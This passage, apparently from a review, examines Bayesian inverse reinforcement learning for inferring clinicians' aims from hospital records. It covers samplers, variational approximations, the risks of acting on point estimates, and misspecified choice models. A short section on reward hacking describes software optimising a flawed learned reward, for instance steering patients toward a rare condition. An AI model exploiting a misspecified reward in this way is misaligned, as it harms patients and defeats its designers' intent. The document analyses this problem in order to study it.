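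Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a flat prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion as states are added. They say this doesn't really restrict the result, because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy. That argument seems to hold for the policy but not for the posterior. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, all treatments become almost equally probable under every candidate reward function, so the records provide little evidence about which candidate is right. If β were raised to compensate, the bound would no longer hold.

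They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using decisions made by simulated agents. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. For a problem with 16 states, they also plotted posterior samples beside true rewards that had produced the same behaviour, and the two sets of points looked similar.

The choice of prior matters more as the number of rewards grows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for an analyst with no information, a prior peaked at zero if most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals. In a hospital, the two-peaked prior might suit an analyst who thinks clinicians care mostly about discharge and death.

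### Starting from the Q-values

Computing rewards from Q-values is much easier than computing Q-values from rewards. Suppose a treatment has a Q-value of 10 and is equally likely to lead to a state whose best Q-value is 9 or one whose best Q-value is 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the immediate reward must be 10 − 0.99 × 7, or 3.07. This takes one subtraction per state and treatment and doesn't require searching for a policy.

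Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this observation to build a sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes a set of Q-values and computes the rewards they imply. It then uses the rewards to evaluate the prior and the Q-values to evaluate the likelihood, with a correction factor for the change of variables between Q-values and rewards. Because each step is a simple formula, the software can also calculate the gradient, the direction in which the posterior probability rises fastest. ValueWalk uses the gradient to take long steps that still land on probable reward functions, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

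Bajgar and colleagues compared three samplers on gridworlds, toy problems in which an agent moves between the squares of a board. The table shows how many seconds of computing each sampler needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. The middle column shows a version of PolicyWalk that they sped up with the same long steps.

| States | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with long steps | PolicyWalk |
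|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 144 | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, drawing a thousand independent samples would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and about 13 minutes with ValueWalk. On the smallest board, statistical tests detected no difference between the two methods' posteriors, so ValueWalk's speed did not come from a less accurate approximation.

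These figures assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities, which is rarely true in a hospital. ValueWalk can also sample the transition probabilities along with the rewards, so that the posterior covers uncertainty about the effects of treatments as well as about what clinicians want. For patients described by continuous measurements, a neural network has to replace the table of Q-values. If the analyst has only recorded cases, ValueWalk uses each patient's actual next state in place of all the states that could have followed, which Bajgar and colleagues call a crude approximation.

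The large version is also slow. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, training took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor. Bajgar and colleagues did not test ValueWalk on patient records.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling one

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), a method designed with hospital records in mind. AVRIL trains only once. Training a single network on intensive-care data took minutes, so repeating it thousands of times would be impractical.

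AVRIL doesn't draw samples from the posterior. It picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior, an approach known as variational inference. Chan and van der Schaar use a normal distribution for the reward in each state, or for each state and treatment, and a neural network supplies its mean and variance. The usual objective for such a fit is

(average log-likelihood of the decisions) − (divergence of the fitted distribution from the prior)

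where the average is over reward functions drawn from the fitted distribution. The first term pulls the distribution towards rewards that explain the decisions, and the second holds it near the prior.

This objective still needs Q-values for every reward function drawn. Chan and van der Schaar avoid computing them by training a second network that produces one set of Q-values directly. They then tie the two networks together. For a patient who received treatment *a* in state *s* and then treatment *a′* in state *s′*, the Q-values imply a reward of Q(*s*, *a*) − γQ(*s′*, *a′*), and this implied reward must be reasonably probable under the fitted distribution. The final objective adds up three terms for each record:

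log P(*a* | *s*) − divergence of the reward distribution at (*s*, *a*) from the prior + λ × log probability of the implied reward

The first term alone would only train the software to copy clinicians. The number λ sets how strongly the Q-values and the reward distribution must agree.

With the objective as printed, AVRIL's distribution doesn't narrow just because there are more records of the same kind. All three terms of the objective are sums over the records, so copying every record ten times would make the objective ten times larger, and the same reward distribution would still maximise it. The distribution's width depends on λ and on how much the implied rewards vary. An exact posterior, by contrast, responds to extra data. In the anticoagulant example, going from 9 patients treated out of 10 to 90 out of 100 cut the probability of *w* = 8 from 0.28 to 0.04.

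Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, with patients' conditions and treatments recorded once a day. One task was to predict whether clinicians would ventilate a patient. The other was to predict both that decision and whether they would give antibiotics, which made four options. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both tasks, compared with methods that included simply copying the clinicians. A new policy trained only on AVRIL's inferred reward did slightly worse than AVRIL's own policy.

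The inferred rewards also looked medically sensible. The reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below the average for intensive care, and in a simpler linear version, blood pressure had the largest effect on how good a state was. But these results are little evidence that the uncertainty is accurate. The predictions came from the Q-value network, which is a single estimate, so they would have been just as accurate if the reward distribution had been far too wide or too narrow.

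To examine the uncertainty directly, Chan and van der Schaar used a gridworld where they knew the true rewards. The standard deviation of the inferred reward was high in squares that the demonstrator rarely or never visited and low elsewhere. A medical system could use this measure of uncertainty to flag patients unlike any in the records.

### What the approximation loses

However, avoiding a state is also evidence about it. Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a board of nine squares, with the agent starting in the top left corner, a goal worth 10 in the top right corner, and a hazard worth −30 between them. In 50 steps of demonstration, the expert always walked around the hazard. Anyone who knew how the board worked would conclude that the hazard square was bad, and the samplers did give it a strongly negative reward. AVRIL rated it no worse than most other squares because it has no model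 of transitions, so it could not take into account the shorter route through the hazard. A version with a model of transitions fixed this.

Suppose clinicians work hard to keep patients out of a dangerous condition, and succeed. The records then contain few patients in that condition. A method without a model of what treatments do would give an uncertain estimate of how bad the condition is, even though the clinicians' efforts to avoid it are good evidence that it is very bad.

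Some of AVRIL's distributions were also so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely improbable under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL's use of a single set of Q-values. The rewards have to agree with that set, so their distributions leave out the uncertainty about the Q-values. The true posterior for the hazard also had a long tail of very bad values, which AVRIL's normal distribution can't capture because it is symmetric. A system that has to estimate how bad a complication might be would lose that tail, the part of the distribution it most needs.

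Fitting a distribution separately for each state also loses information about how the states' rewards depend on each other, though it still shows that each reward is uncertain. In the sampled posterior, the goal could have a negative reward, but only if the other squares had negative rewards too. The expert might have headed for the goal because it was good, or because reaching it ended a bad episode. Discharge from hospital is ambiguous in the same way, because clinicians may value discharge itself or may think each further day in hospital does harm.

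The anticoagulant example shows how this can matter for advice. Suppose that doctors with β = 10 treat 80.2% of past patients, so that treating is worth 0.14 to them. Recall that this value fits both *w* = 8 and a doctor who gives bleeding no weight but deducts 0.16 for blood tests and inconvenience, and suppose that the two explanations are equally probable. Now store the two numbers separately, so that *w* is 0 or 8 with equal probability, and the deduction is 0 or 0.16 with equal probability. Half of the probability goes to combinations that the records contradict:

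| *w* | Deduction | Predicted treatment rate | Value of treating the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 80.2% | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 80.2% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 95.3% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 45.0% | −0.66 |

The last two rows have no support in the data, yet they supply both the best and the worst case for the new patient.

Variational methods tend to avoid such impossible combinations by making each separate distribution narrower, but this understates the uncertainty about each weight. If two weights have a normal posterior with a correlation of −0.95, the best independent approximation by the usual criterion gives each weight a standard deviation only 31% as large as the true one. The system then appears certain about both weights, although the records determine little more than their combination.

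The argument for accepting these losses is speed, since AVRIL took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. Both performed close to the expert with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to reach that level. Bajgar and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the expert's choices in 100 new demonstrations. With more data, ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more confident, while AVRIL's became less confident on average. With little data on the landing task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000, although there were only four actions to choose from.

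Bajgar and colleagues think both kinds of method can be useful. An analyst could run the slow sampler on a small version of a problem to find the shape of the posterior, then choose a fast approximation that can represent that shape.

### Learning the likelihood from doctors with known aims

All of these methods rely on the Boltzmann formula and a chosen β. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, replace the formula with examples. They assume the analyst has decisions from several training tasks with known reward functions, and wants to infer the reward function behind a few decisions in a new task. In a hospital, those few decisions could come from a clinician who has treated few patients.

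KD-BIRL stands for kernel density Bayesian IRL. A kernel is a function that gives a high weight to nearby points and a low weight to distant ones. To judge how probable a decision would be under a candidate reward function R, the method looks for training records with similar reward functions and measures how many of them contain a similar state and treatment:

P(*s*, *a* | R) ≈ Σ K(distance from (*s*, *a*) to (*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ)) × K′(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σ K′(distance from R to Rⱼ)

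Both sums run over the training records *j*, and K and K′ are the kernels. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior gives a posterior, as before. The likelihoods contain no Q-values, so the sampler does not have to solve a decision problem at each step.

Suppose three doctors are known to have weights of 1, 2 and 8 on bleeding, and have treated 94.3%, 93.1% and 80.2% of similar patients. For a doctor with a weight of 5, a narrow kernel gives a treatment rate of about 87%, roughly the average of the last two rates, because the weights of 2 and 8 are equally close to 5 and the weight of 1 is farther away. The Boltzmann formula with β = 10 gives 88%. The kernel estimate doesn't require anyone to choose β, because the training records show how often doctors with known aims depart from them. This helps because decisions alone can't separate a doctor's aims from her reliability, but it depends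 on the new doctor being about as reliable as the others.

It also depends on the new doctor seeing similar patients. The estimate is for the state and treatment together, so a doctor who sees sicker patients could appear to have different aims, even if she treats each patient as her colleagues would.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that their posterior is consistent, meaning that as the numbers of training records and new records both grow without limit, nearly all the probability goes to reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem requires training tasks that cover the whole range of possible reward functions, and a prior that gives some probability to reward functions close to the true one. It doesn't guarantee a single answer, because the records can't distinguish between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. It also gives no rate of convergence,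 so a hospital can't use it to work out how many patients would be enough.

Kernel methods such as KD-BIRL work poorly with many dimensions. On a board of 25 squares, each with its own reward, KD-BIRL found the right goal but inferred the wrong reward for some of the other squares. The medical experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment that describes each patient with 46 measurements, so the researchers trained a network to compress the measurements and the treatment into three features, and inferred one weight for each feature.

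The experiment covered four settings with different true weights, and in each, KD-BIRL also had demonstrations from four other known reward functions. The score was expected value difference (EVD), the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for an inferred reward function. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, KD-BIRL had an EVD lower than or similar to AVRIL's, and its results varied less than those of a version of AVRIL whose prior came from the training tasks.

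The comparison shows the benefit of having extra information more than the benefit of using the same information better. Plain AVRIL had no access to the training tasks, and the other version used only the mean and variance of their rewards. The original Bayesian method was too slow to include. The simulation also fit KD-BIRL's assumptions well, because the demonstrators followed the best policy for rewards built from the same three features that KD-BIRL used. Four known reward functions only sparsely cover a three-dimensional space, so the consistency theorem offers little reassurance at this scale.

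The hardest requirement to meet in practice is a set of clinicians whose reward functions are known. Mandyam and colleagues suggest taking treatment goals from clinical notes. A note may record that the aim is to get a patient off the ventilator, but it is unlikely to record how much that aim matters relative to the others.

### Confidence intervals and sets of rewards

Economists have studied a version of this problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In their models, people always choose what is best for them, but part of each option's value is visible only to the person choosing. If that hidden part follows a certain distribution, the choice probabilities take the same Boltzmann form. Under this interpretation, a doctor who withholds the anticoagulant from one patient in ten is responding to something the records leave out, perhaps that the patient is frail and often falls,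 rather than making a mistake.

Work in this tradition usually reports confidence intervals instead of posteriors. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It needs no prior and assigns no probability to any particular value. In the anticoagulant example with β = 10, a standard interval for *w* based on 9 patients treated out of 10 runs from about −6 to 14, which includes all three candidates and some implausible values. With 90 out of 100, it runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 and excludes *w* = 8. The posterior for ten patients looked more precise only because the prior allowed only 1, 2 and 8.

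Confidence intervals are harder to compute when the clinicians' policy has been estimated with machine learning, because flexible methods have biases that the usual formulas ignore. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, estimate the policy and the transitions on one part of the data, then use another part to calculate a correction that removes most of the bias. In simulations with 10,000 decision-makers, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs. The value of a policy re-optimised after some options change is harder to estimate. Intervals for it contained the true value in 94% of runs with 10,000 decision-makers, but only 90% with 2,500.

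The researchers applied the method to 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. They asked what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.90, they estimated 0.225 fewer visits per episode (interval 0.198 to 0.251) and a gain in value of 0.383 (interval 0.310 to 0.455).

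The value in this calculation counts the inferred reward but leaves out the hidden reasons that sent people to the doctor, so it does not show that people were better off without early visits. If people choose what is best for them, as the model assumes, taking away an option can't make them better off once those reasons are counted. The value can be misread this way even when the intervals are narrow.

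The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the discount factor. To obtain a single reward function, van der Laan and colleagues fixed the reward for working without seeing a doctor at zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home and seeing a doctor on the first day was −1.56 (interval −1.99 to −1.13). With a discount factor of 0.99, it was −0.40 (interval −1.29 to 0.48). The second estimate lies well outside the first interval, so not knowing how much people cared about the future was a larger problem here than sampling error.

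An analyst who doesn't want to fix any reward at zero can report the whole set of reward functions compatible with the decisions. For Boltzmann choices with a known β, discount factor and transitions, van der Laan and colleagues give a formula for this set with one free number for each patient state, equivalent to the one Cao and colleagues derived. The set is useful because some questions have the same answer for every reward function in it. For example, all of them agree on how much better one policy is than another, judged by the clinicians' own aims, as long as patients respond to treatment as they did in the records and the discount factor is unchanged. Under new transition probabilities, reward functions in the set can give different answers, in which case the analyst can report only a range.

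A posterior can give a single number where the set gives a range, but the extra precision comes from the prior. Compatible reward functions have the same likelihood, so the records can never change their relative probabilities. Recall that *w* = 1 with β = 10 and *w* = 8 with β = 20 predict the same treatment rate for the past patients. If the prior makes the first explanation three times as probable as the second, the posterior will too, however many patients the records include. Leaving other explanations aside, the system would then report a 75% chance that the new patient should have the anticoagulant, a figure determined entirely by the prior.

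## What can go wrong when a system acts on one best estimate?

The records of ten past patients left the three weights on bleeding with similar probabilities. The new patient has a bleeding risk of 0.10, so treating this patient is worth 0.30 − 0.10*w*:

| Weight *w* | Posterior probability | Value of treating the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.373 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.280 | −0.50 |

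A system that acts on the most probable weight, 2, recommends the anticoagulant. With the same records, prior and choice model, a system that averages over the posterior for all three weights gets 0.347 × 0.20 + 0.373 × 0.10 − 0.280 × 0.50 = −0.033 and recommends against it.

Treating has a 72% chance of being the better choice, because it is better with either of the two lower weights. But it gains only 0.10 or 0.20 if it is better, and loses 0.50 if it is worse. A system that uses only the most probable weight doesn't take that possible loss into account.

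*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier IRL algorithms fit a framework that returns the single most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir warn that when a posterior has several peaks, its highest peak represents it less well than its mean does.

More data can remove the disagreement. If doctors had treated 90 of 100 past patients, the probability of *w* = 8 would be only 0.04. Treating the new patient would then be worth 0.11 on average, and both systems would recommend it.

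### When the average is enough

Some point estimates are good enough to act on. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward function also has the highest expected reward over the whole posterior. In the example, the mean weight is 3.33, which again gives 0.30 − 0.10 × 3.33 = −0.033.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each patient state. Each state's weight is how often patients reach it under that policy, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the patients' biology, not on the reward function. Averaging the reward functions first and then computing the total therefore gives the same result as computing a total for each reward function and averaging the totals.

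Ramachandran and Amir state the result in terms of loss, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best one for the true reward function. Treating the new patient has an expected loss of 0.280 × 0.50 = 0.140, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.107. They claim that the mean is the right choice for a family of ways to combine losses across patient states, but their argument holds only when the losses are added. A hospital that cared most about the largest loss in any state might do better with another policy.

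A system therefore needs only the mean if it is risk-neutral, must decide now, and cannot learn more or pass the decision to someone else. Even then, this result holds only under two further conditions.

Acting on an average weight can lead to the wrong decision when the system is also uncertain about the effects of treatment. Suppose that two explanations fit the records equally well. In one, a bleed is twice as bad as a clot and the drug causes bleeding in 12% of patients like this one. In the other, a bleed is six times as bad as a clot and the drug causes bleeding in 4%. The benefit of treatment is 0.30 in both cases, so its net value is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. But if the system averages the weight and the risk separately, it gets a weight of 4 and a risk of 8%, for a net value of 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. It would then withhold the drug even though treating is better under both explanations.

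The other condition is that the candidates share a common scale. So far, a clot has counted as 1 under every candidate. Suppose an analyst divides each candidate's values by its *w*, so that a bleed counts as 1 instead, and multiplies β by *w* to compensate. The predicted treatment rates and the posterior stay the same. But treating the new patient is now worth 0.20, 0.05 or −0.0625, depending on the candidate, and the average is 0.071, so the system recommends the drug.

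The first scale assumes that the badness of a clot is fixed and the badness of a bleed is uncertain, and the second assumes the reverse. Decisions alone can't show which scale is right. Using the same β for every candidate doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that doctors with different aims are equally reliable on the chosen scale.

Even a correct mean leaves out how much the candidates differ. A system certain that *w* is 3.33 would also calculate a value of −0.033 for treatment, and the decision would be close. Under the posterior above, however, treatment is either moderately good or very bad. That difference matters if the system can ask a question, guard against the worst cases or defer to a doctor.

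### How optimisation finds the errors

An error in an estimate does more damage when software searches for the option with the highest value. Suppose 25 doses for sepsis are equally good, and software estimates the value of each with a random error of typical size 0.1. On average, the highest of the 25 estimates will be about 0.2 too high, and the software will recommend the dose with that estimate. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in Q-learning, which repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy value estimates. One remedy is to train two networks, one to choose the treatment and the other to estimate its value.

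Errors tend to be largest where there are few data. If the typical error is 0.1 for a dose given 100 times, it is about 0.01 for a dose given 10,000 times, so a badly inflated estimate is probably for the rarer dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests treatment software on simulated patients, warns that learning values directly from fixed records can overestimate the value of treatments that the records hardly cover.

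If a reward function sets the reward for a rare condition too high, the error barely changes a description of past care, but software that plans with that reward may steer patients towards the condition. Rewards based on sensible-seeming measures can also mislead. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, give the example of a reward of 1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. They expect it to encourage treatments that raise blood pressure directly, which may not help the patient recover.

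*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a strict test for this danger. A substitute reward function is "hackable" if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward function. If the true weight on bleeding is 8, a substitute weight of 2 passes this test on the past patients alone, because treating them is better under either weight, but it fails once the new patient is included.

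The paper concludes that learned reward functions may be best viewed as aids to learning a policy, and that software perhaps shouldn't treat them as specifications to optimise. It also acknowledges that the strict definition weakens this conclusion, because a single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to fail the test, even if limited optimisation would never reach the worse one.

### A reward function as evidence about one setting

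*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to reward functions that people write by hand. It treats the written function as evidence of what its designer wants, mainly in the setting the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

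Their model of the designer resembles the choice model for doctors:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, in the design setting, of following the written reward)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Computing a posterior over true reward functions from this also requires a sum over every reward function she could have written. The formula uses only behaviour in the design setting, so a design setting without lava provides no evidence about how bad lava is.

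Suppose a designer sets *w* = 2 for the anticoagulant system with only the past patients in mind. Software that always picks the better option would treat all of them whether *w* was 1, 2 or 8. If she considered only these three weights, her choice of 2 is no evidence about which is true. With equal priors, the three weights remain equally probable, and treating the new patient has an expected value of −0.067. Software that took her weight literally would calculate that value as 0.10.

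Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The design map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the test map was lava. One robot followed the written reward literally. Another sampled reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case result under those samples. The second robot avoided lava far more reliably, even when the designer had built no lava detector. All the methods did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

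Planning with the posterior mean would have lost this advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean and ignores the uncertainty. If the prior for lava's reward is centred on zero and the design setting gives no evidence about lava, the posterior mean is also zero, and the robot plans as if lava carried no penalty.

The worst-case method also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, which in medicine might include a new drug. It needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function.

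*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) treats medical rewards as imperfect observations of an underlying objective. Similarly, a reward function inferred from one hospital's records is mainly evidence about the patients and treatments in those records.

### A diabetes reward function that favoured the middle state

In *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (2013), Asoh, Shiro and colleagues applied Ramachandran and Amir's method to records from the University of Tokyo Hospital. The records contained 801 sequences of visits by heart patients, 32,198 visits in total, usually about a month apart. They described each patient by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and divided the results into normal, medium and severe at cut-offs of 6.0 and 8.0.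 The treatments were 38 combinations of drug groups.

The reward depended only on the patient's state, and the three rewards had to add up to 1. Starting from a flat prior, the method gave 0.01 for normal, 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for severe, with a probability of nearly 1. Software that pursued this objective would aim to keep a patient's blood sugar moderately high rather than bring it down to normal.

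Asoh and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and suggest several explanations. Many patients were already in the medium state when they came to the hospital, and keeping them there may have been the best doctors could hope for. The model may also have been too simple, or have ignored important differences among doctors and patients. The best policy for the inferred reward did not match the doctors' decisions very well, which is another reason to doubt that the reward describes their aims.

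The likelihood formula may offer another explanation. In the standard choice model, the denominator sums over the treatments available in the patient's current state. Asoh and colleagues print a formula that sums over every treatment in every state, as if doctors chose the patient's condition as well as the treatment. Under that formula, a reward function can fit well just by giving high values to common states.

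About 65.0% of the observations were in the medium state, 17.8% in the normal state and 17.2% in the severe state. When a reward function puts nearly all the reward on one state, its fit to the data follows the same order. The log-likelihood is −143,568 for medium, −159,878 for normal and −162,928 for severe (closer to zero is a better fit).

By a rough calculation, giving equal probability to all 114 combinations of state and treatment would score about −152,500. Matching only the shares of the three states, with every drug combination equally probable, would raise the score to about −145,800. This gain is three quarters of the improvement that the medium reward achieves, and it uses no information about which drugs doctors prescribed. The inferred reward may therefore reflect the states patients were in more than the states doctors wanted them to be in.

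### How much treatment policies depend on the reward

Changing the reward can change a policy even when the patient records stay the same. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) compared seven reward functions using data on 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. Each one rewarded changes in some combination of organ failure scores, blood pressure, lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), blood oxygen and clotting time. The table gives the paper's estimated mortality for each policy.

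| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Organ failure scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ failure scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of these | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own decisions | 14.5% |

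The estimates span almost six percentage points. Blood pressure and lactate produced the worst policy on their own but were part of the best combination, so a designer who tested each group separately might have discarded them. However, the estimates are retrospective, and Yu and Huang warn that such evaluations can mislead, for example when unrecorded factors affected both treatment and survival. The table is better evidence that the choice of reward matters than that any of these policies would save lives.

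Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested many more policies. They used 1,118 Dutch intensive-care admissions to learn ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19. Their reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes such as death and length of stay, and they tried six weightings of the two parts. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under the weighting used to train them, but 44% of those no longer performed well when the researchers evaluated them under the other weightings. A hospital that trained and tested policies with only one weighting would have missed this problem.

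Roggeveen and colleagues also write that small changes in a reward function can profoundly affect the resulting policies. They cite *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, an earlier sensitivity analysis of sepsis software by Lu, Shahn and colleagues.

Recent studies still set such trade-offs by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026) describes a reward of +15 if a patient avoids acute kidney injury in the three days after surgery, −15 if not, and −1.75 for each state of low blood pressure. Ignoring discounting, one kidney injury therefore lowers the total reward by 30 points, as much as about 17 states of low blood pressure.

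*Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy* (2025) examined when patients with severe brain injuries should receive a feeding tube or a breathing tube through the neck. Raising or lowering all the rewards by 50% left the ranking of early, standard and delayed procedures unchanged, but this test could not have changed the ranking because it only rescaled the reward function.

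Changing one weight at a time was a more useful test. For feeding tubes, the most this changed the gap between the top two options was about 29 points, from an original gap of about 210. The ranking therefore seems robust to the changes tested, but the reward itself is debatable. Survival scored 15 points more than death, and each day in hospital subtracted 1 point, so a death counted the same as 15 extra days in hospital.

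A single learned reward can also contain useful medical information. *Smart Imitator* (2025) reports that its learned reward function gave higher scores to patients who survived, although the researchers had not trained it on mortality. This is encouraging, but a function that only measured how ill patients were could do the same, so the result does not show that pursuing higher scores improves survival.

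To try to choose a better reward function in advance, Xu and colleagues have a language model write several candidates, then score them on past records and keep the one with the best balance of scores. They report that the resulting policies outperformed those trained with standard rewards on three intensive-care tasks. But the result is still a point estimate, and the discarded candidates could have shown which recommendations depended on the choice of reward. Xu and colleagues note that researchers can't check a clinical reward by trying it out on patients, as they could in a game.

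### Are errors about treatment effects worse?

One could object that the reward function is secondary, because software trained on records is often wrong about what treatments do. Treatments that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients, such as aggressive treatment for sepsis, can look harmful even if they help, and no choice of reward will correct that. Roggeveen and colleagues warn that estimates of a policy's value can become extremely biased and noisy when the policy recommends treatments that doctors rarely used. Perera and colleagues list both biased data and misaligned rewards as risks, without ranking them.

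In the anticoagulant example, the weight on bleeding and the risk of bleeding affect the decision only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. Which one matters more depends on how uncertain each is. Suppose trials put the new patient's bleeding risk between 0.05 and 0.20. Across that range, treating is better with *w* = 1 and worse with *w* = 8. The risk changes the decision only with *w* = 2. Here the uncertainty about the reward matters more, but a wider range of risks or a narrower range of weights could reverse that.

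The objection is probably right for much of the work on intensive care, where researchers have to estimate the effects of many doses from records of patients whose doses were not randomly assigned. It is weaker for treatments tested in large trials, because the trials reduce uncertainty about effects but not about how to value them.

The sensitivity studies can't show which problem is larger, because their estimates of how well each policy performs depend on the same imperfect records. A fairer comparison would vary the reward and the assumed treatment effects separately over plausible ranges for the same patients, and count how often the recommendation changed in each case.

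## When is the posterior confidently wrong?

A posterior measures uncertainty only within the assumptions behind it. In the anticoagulant example, it divides all the probability among three weights on bleeding. All three use the same choice model, so the posterior assigns no probability to that model being wrong. Statisticians call an inference misspecified when its assumptions do not match how people actually made the decisions. More records can then make the posterior narrower without making it more accurate, and a system that averages over it correctly can still give bad advice.

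### Ten thousand patients and the wrong β

Suppose the doctors' true values are *w* = 8 and β = 20. They treat 94.3% of the past patients. Treating the new patient is worth −0.50, so they would be right not to treat. The analyst fixes β at 10 and assigns equal prior probability to *w* = 1, 2 and 8. The table shows what happens as records accumulate.

| Past patients | Treated | Probability of *w* = 1 | Probability of *w* = 2 | Probability of *w* = 8 | Calculated value of treating the new patient |
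|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.347 | 0.373 | 0.280 | −0.033 |
| 100 | 94 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.0002 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 943 | 0.771 | 0.229 | less than 10^−35 | 0.177 |
| 10,000 | 9,427 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | less than 10^−350 | 0.200 |

With ten patients, the system correctly withholds the drug. With 100, it recommends the drug, and with 10,000, it assigns almost all the probability to treatment being worth 0.20. The true weight was among the candidates from the start, but the extra records reduced its probability to nearly zero.

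The odds between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 grow because each patient adds a little evidence. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

0.9427 × ln(0.9427 / 0.9309) + 0.0573 × ln(0.0573 / 0.0691) ≈ 0.00115

per patient. Over 10,000 patients that comes to about 11.5, and e^11.5 is about 100,000, so the odds for *w* = 1 are about 100,000 to 1. In general, a posterior concentrates on whichever candidate predicts the decisions best on average, even if none of the candidates is true.

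Checking how well the model fits these records would not reveal the problem, because *w* = 1 with β = 10 predicts a treatment rate of exactly 94.3%.

### How hospital decisions depart from the choice model

Hospital decisions can violate the choice model in other ways, and several of them would mislead an analyst who had β exactly right.

Doctors often follow a habit or a protocol without weighing the options. Suppose 71% of the past patients received the anticoagulant automatically under a hospital protocol. Doctors with *w* = 8 and β = 10 decided about the other 29% and treated 80.2% of them. The overall treatment rate is again 94.3% (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.802). An analyst who assumes that doctors considered every case will infer *w* = 1.

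Mistaken beliefs about a treatment can push the estimate the other way. Suppose the doctors have *w* = 2 and β = 10, but think the drug causes bleeding in 8% of past patients when the real figure is 2%. They then value treatment at 0.30 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.14, so they treat 80.2% of patients. The analyst, using the correct 2%, infers *w* = 8. The system would withhold the drug from the new patient, although treatment is worth 0.10 by the doctors' own values.

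Bed shortages change which options doctors have. Suppose doctors would send 90% of patients with some condition to intensive care, but the unit is full half the time, so the records show that 45% went. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the value of intensive care is the log odds of choosing it, which is 2.2 for a rate of 90% and −0.2 for 45%. An analyst who assumes a bed was always available would therefore conclude that the doctors think intensive care is slightly harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the same kind of error in robots that learn from people. In its most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about a person's options moves strongly towards the opposite of the person's true reward function.

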